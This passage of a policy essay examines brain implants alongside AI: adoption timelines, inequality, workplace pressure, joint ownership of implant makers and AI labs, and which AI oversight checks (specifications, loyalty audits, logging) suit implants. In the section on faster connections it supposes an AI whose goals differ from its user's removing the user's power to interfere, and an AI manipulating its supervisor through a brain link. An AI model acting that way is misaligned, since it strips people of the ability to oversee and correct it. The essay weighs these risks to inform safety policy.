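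In 2017 Musk told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use the technology in about eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked for patients. This period ends in 2027, and Neuralink is still testing its implants only in patients. UNIAN reports that the company now plans to implant healthy people by 2030. The technologist Ramez Naam suggested to Urban that it might be 50 years before people began to get implants for reasons other than disability.

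Even if healthy people begin receiving implants by 2030, billions would need them for Musk's argument to hold. At Neuralink's target of 20,000 implants a year, reaching one billion people would take 50,000 years. Cochlear implants are safe, effective and widely insured, yet surgeons had implanted only about a million worldwide by 2022, after the FDA first approved one in 1984. Many poor countries have fewer than one neurosurgeon per million people. A surgical robot could reduce the need for surgeons, but patients would still need scans, operating theatres and follow-up care.

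If implants did improve healthy people's abilities, the first buyers would probably be well paid already. In this invented example, an implant costs $60,000 and raises a worker's output and pay by 20 percent:

| | Worker earning $50,000 | Worker earning $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay each year | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 6 years | 18 months |

The higher earner has a much stronger reason to buy an implant. If only that worker buys one, their pay rises from 4 times the lower earner's to 4.8 times. If a public insurer bought implants for both, the ratio would stay at 4, although the gap in dollars would still grow. Public funding would therefore remove much of the extra inequality, but paying for brain surgery on healthy people would be hard to justify while patients were waiting for treatment.

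Enhancement could also narrow gaps if it helped weaker performers most. In a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 percent on average but by 34 percent among the least skilled and newest workers. An implant might have a similar effect among its users, although people without one would still fall behind. The workers in the study used ordinary computers, so some of the benefit is available without surgery.

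People might feel compelled to get implants even if nobody forced them. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told a TED audience in April 2026 that a colleague would get one first, and that others would hold out for a while but eventually give in because the advantages would be hard to compete with. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in the same report of the talk (reposted by SoylentNews, 2026), called the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted". She wants developers to make AI that protects privacy and helps people flourish.

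In 2006 Wisconsin barred anyone from requiring a person to have a microchip implanted, and several other states have passed similar laws. A rule like this would stop an employer from ordering staff to have brain implants, but Phoenix was describing pressure from competition. Legislators could go further and forbid employers from preferring applicants who have implants for enhancement. That rule would have to protect people who use implants because of a disability, and employers could evade it by rewarding higher output.

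### Does a faster connection give control?

By Musk's own figures, implants would hardly reduce the difference in speed between people and machines. A computer communicating at a trillion bits per second is ten billion times as fast as a person at 100. If an implant made the person a thousand times faster, the computer would still be ten million times as fast. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is about a ninth of the peak that Musk says people already reach.

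The brain's own speed may limit what implants can do. In 2024 the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *Neuron* that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing or solving a Rubik's cube, even though their senses take in around a billion. They predicted that a brain implant would not exceed this rate and suggested that Musk could just use a telephone. In the University of Pennsylvania interview *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?*, a researcher expresses a similar doubt and would have people make the high-level decisions and leave the details to machines. Future implants might convey ideas faster than words can, but nobody has shown this.

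The pseudonymous writer niplav raises a more basic objection in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The essay argues that "merging" with AI mostly means interacting with it faster. Someone with a keyboard can already correct an AI, inspect its workings and rate its plans. An implant would let them do these things faster, but that won't help much if they don't know how to make an AI safe.

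The essay adds that an implant would speed people up by a constant factor while AI continues to improve. If AI capability doubles every D months, a gain of G times in human speed lasts for:

D × log₂(G) months

The table assumes that capability doubles every six months and that people must supervise AI faster in proportion to its capability.

| How much faster the implant makes people | Time until AI progress cancels the gain |
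|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | about 20 months |
| 100 times | about 40 months |
| 1,000 times | about 60 months |

The six-month doubling time is an assumption, but a reasonable one. METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a tenfold gain would last about 23 months. Implants have improved much more slowly. Arbaugh reached about 8 bits per second in 2024, and Neuralink's record two and a half years later is 1.4 times as high. Doubling every six months would have made it 32 times as high.

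Twenty months of better supervision could still matter a lot if researchers used them to solve a critical safety problem. People also may not need to keep pace with AI to control it, since a supervisor who reviews only the most important decisions needs good judgment more than speed. niplav also accepts that implants might help AI systems learn what people value, or let a person follow an AI's reasoning in real time and notice bad plans. After collecting these arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by about half, but still thought other safety work was more promising.

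Even if faster communication helped, Musk's comparison with the brain fails on the point most important to safety. The limbic system is not cleverer than the cortex and does not pursue separate goals, whereas an AI might be cleverer than its user and have goals of its own. If those goals differed from the user's, the AI would have a reason to remove the user's power to interfere. The merge is therefore safe only if the AI already wants what the user wants, which is the problem Musk hoped the merge would solve. Merged pairs would also be at a competitive disadvantage once AI could do most tasks better than people, because the human would slow the AI down.

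Musk's plan also needs information to travel in both directions. A connection that can write to the brain gives the AI, or whoever controls it, a way to influence the person who is supposed to be in charge. Urban himself warned that a hacker might change someone's vote without their knowing. niplav notes that a device that only reads the brain would avoid this danger. But it would fall short of what Musk has described, because the AI's answers would still have to reach the user through their eyes and ears.

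### One owner for the implant and the AI

Musk's companies already provide most of the technology needed to connect a brain to an AI model. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX also runs data centres and the satellite internet service Starlink. Neuralink remains a separate company, but one participant in its speech trial uses xAI's Grok Voice to speak. In future, Musk's companies could supply a user's implant, internet connection, AI model and synthetic voice, and a dispute with one company could put the user's access to the others' services at risk.

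Altman's connections are looser. Merge Labs, which came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026, wants to reach brain cells with ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) names Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". It says the two companies will work together on AI models for science, and that BCIs will benefit from "AI operating systems" that can infer a user's intent from weak and noisy signals. Such software would often have to guess, so its owner would have considerable influence over how the device interpreted the user's signals.

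Some reports credit OpenAI with Merge Labs' whole funding round of about $250 million, but Bain Capital, the games executive Gabe Newell and others also invested, and Business Today's *OpenAI backs Sam Altman's brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs* (2026) says OpenAI did not disclose its share. At the reported valuation of $850 million, the whole round would have bought at most about 30 percent of the company, so this investment alone did not give OpenAI a majority.

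Altman still has a conflict of interest. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, points out that OpenAI's technology could make Merge Labs more valuable, and a successful Merge Labs device could bring OpenAI more users. Altman leads OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, so he could benefit from a deal that was generous to Merge Labs but poor value for OpenAI. The report adds that OpenAI has commercial agreements with Helion and Oklo, two nuclear energy companies linked to him. None of this shows that the Merge Labs deal was unfair. OpenAI could address most of the concern by publishing the terms and confirming that directors with no stake in Merge Labs approved them.

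Investors and founders also link some of these companies. General Catalyst has backed both Bridge and Anthropic. Bridge and Merge Labs grew out of the same non-profit laboratory.

Joint control has advantages for patients, since a maker with a strong AI partner could improve its decoders faster and at lower cost. But the implant might work only with the owner's AI, or work noticeably worse with any other. A customer who disliked that AI would then need surgery to switch to another. An AI company could also use recordings from implants to train models that rivals could not match.

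Structural separation would remove these incentives but also the advantages. A milder remedy would be a rule giving users a choice of AI. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms to let people change their default search engine, browser or virtual assistant, but it normally applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A rule for implants would have to apply from the first sale. The maker could still test outside software for safety, provided it held its own AI to the same test. Many users would probably keep the default. When something went wrong, the implant maker and the AI provider might blame each other, so the rule should specify which of them has to fix it.

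### Which concentration could come first

Implant makers differ from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, in ways that matter for predicting which of the two could gain dangerous power sooner.

| | Implant makers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Scale today | About 100 people with implanted BCIs, from all makers | More than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone by October 2025 |
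| Replacing human cooperation | No: implants connect people to machines but do not do their jobs | Possibly, if AI takes over the work of employees, officials and soldiers |
| Direct access to users | Very close: signals from inside the skull, and perhaps stimulation later | Less close but much wider: conversations, documents and tasks |
| Ease of exit | Hard: removal requires surgery | Usually easy for one person, harder for an organisation that has replaced staff with AI |
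| Likely timing | First US approval perhaps in 2030, for people with ALS | Market and political influence now; AI beyond all human intelligence by about 2031, on Musk's forecast |

The 2030 estimate is based on Neuralink's pivotal trial. Unwire, a Hong Kong technology site, reports that participants should expect to take part for about 24 months. It also cites a US government commission's estimate that the FDA might take 12 to 18 months to review a new kind of brain implant. If every participant had surgery in January 2027, approval would come between January and July 2030. Recruitment will probably continue after January 2027, which would delay approval, although the FDA might accept results from before the full 24 months.

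If Musk's forecasts are right, AI will surpass all human intelligence at about the time the first patients can buy his implant. He told Urban in 2017 that superintelligence should not arrive too long before a merged interface, but on his current predictions it will arrive long before billions of people could have one. Altman also expects AI to come first. He wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence".

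Both men profit from excitement about AI, which is a reason to be cautious about their dates. But the order in which powerful AI and widespread implants arrive does not depend on those dates being right. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to slow AI's effects, but even on their view AI companies already have vast numbers of users. Implant makers still need approval, surgeons and a reason for healthy people to want the device. AI might speed up implant research enormously, as OpenAI hopes, but powerful AI would then have come first. The most likely exception is a good headset, which could spread without surgery.

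AI companies may not need implants to get closer to their users. Altman wants to build a new kind of consumer device because an AI on a phone or laptop cannot detect most of what happens in its owner's life, such as a conversation in the same room. Antena 3's *OpenAI construiește o nouă „casă” pentru AI* reports that he wants AI to recognize, for example, when it should keep a secret because someone has walked in. Such a device would record signals less intimate than those from an implant, but it could collect information about everyone nearby, including people who had not agreed to it.

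Implants are a greater concern than AI when it comes to power over individuals. A few dozen people already depend on Neuralink for the device in their heads, and few chatbot users depend so completely on a company. Lawmakers worried about control of governments and economies should give priority to AI, but implant users need protection now.

### Which AI checks would transfer to implants

Some of the checks proposed for AI would work well for implant software, because a decoder is an AI system. Makers could publish a specification of how the decoder behaves, including how strongly it corrects unlikely words, what it filters and how much it may stimulate the brain. Doctors and users could then check the device against the specification. Digital fingerprints of approved software would also be easy to adapt to implants.

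Audits for secret loyalties might even be simpler for a speech decoder than for a general AI model. An auditor could replay recordings of participants trying to say the names of two politicians and count the errors. If the decoder got one name wrong 5 percent of the time and the other 8 percent, about 1,050 attempts at each name would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. At Casey Harrell's average speed, all those attempts would take less than 40 minutes. A fair decoder might still make more errors on one name because of how it sounds, so the auditor would need to compare it with similar names. The test would also miss a bias that appeared only in particular circumstances, so it could not replace the deeper audits proposed for AI models.

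It is harder for several suppliers to check one another when each person has only one implant. A second decoder could run on the same signals and warn the user when the two outputs differed, but only if the implant maker allowed other companies' software to connect. Employees of implant makers could use the same whistleblower protections as employees of AI companies. Outside evaluators placed inside a company would be most useful where one owner controlled both an implant maker and an AI developer, since they could see whether recordings were passing from the first to the second.

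Logging customers' activity suits AI services better than brain implants. An AI company can check its business customers' activity for signs of a coup, but a similar log from a speech implant would record everything a person said through it, including private conversations. Regulators should limit the monitoring of implants to faults and security breaches, and minimize how much of the content is stored.

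Exemptions for small implant companies would also be a mistake. Such exemptions make sense for AI because a start-up with a weak model is unlikely to threaten a government. An implant maker with 30 users may not threaten a government either, but it can still take away a user's ability to speak. Rules about filters, updates and continued support should therefore apply from the first patient.
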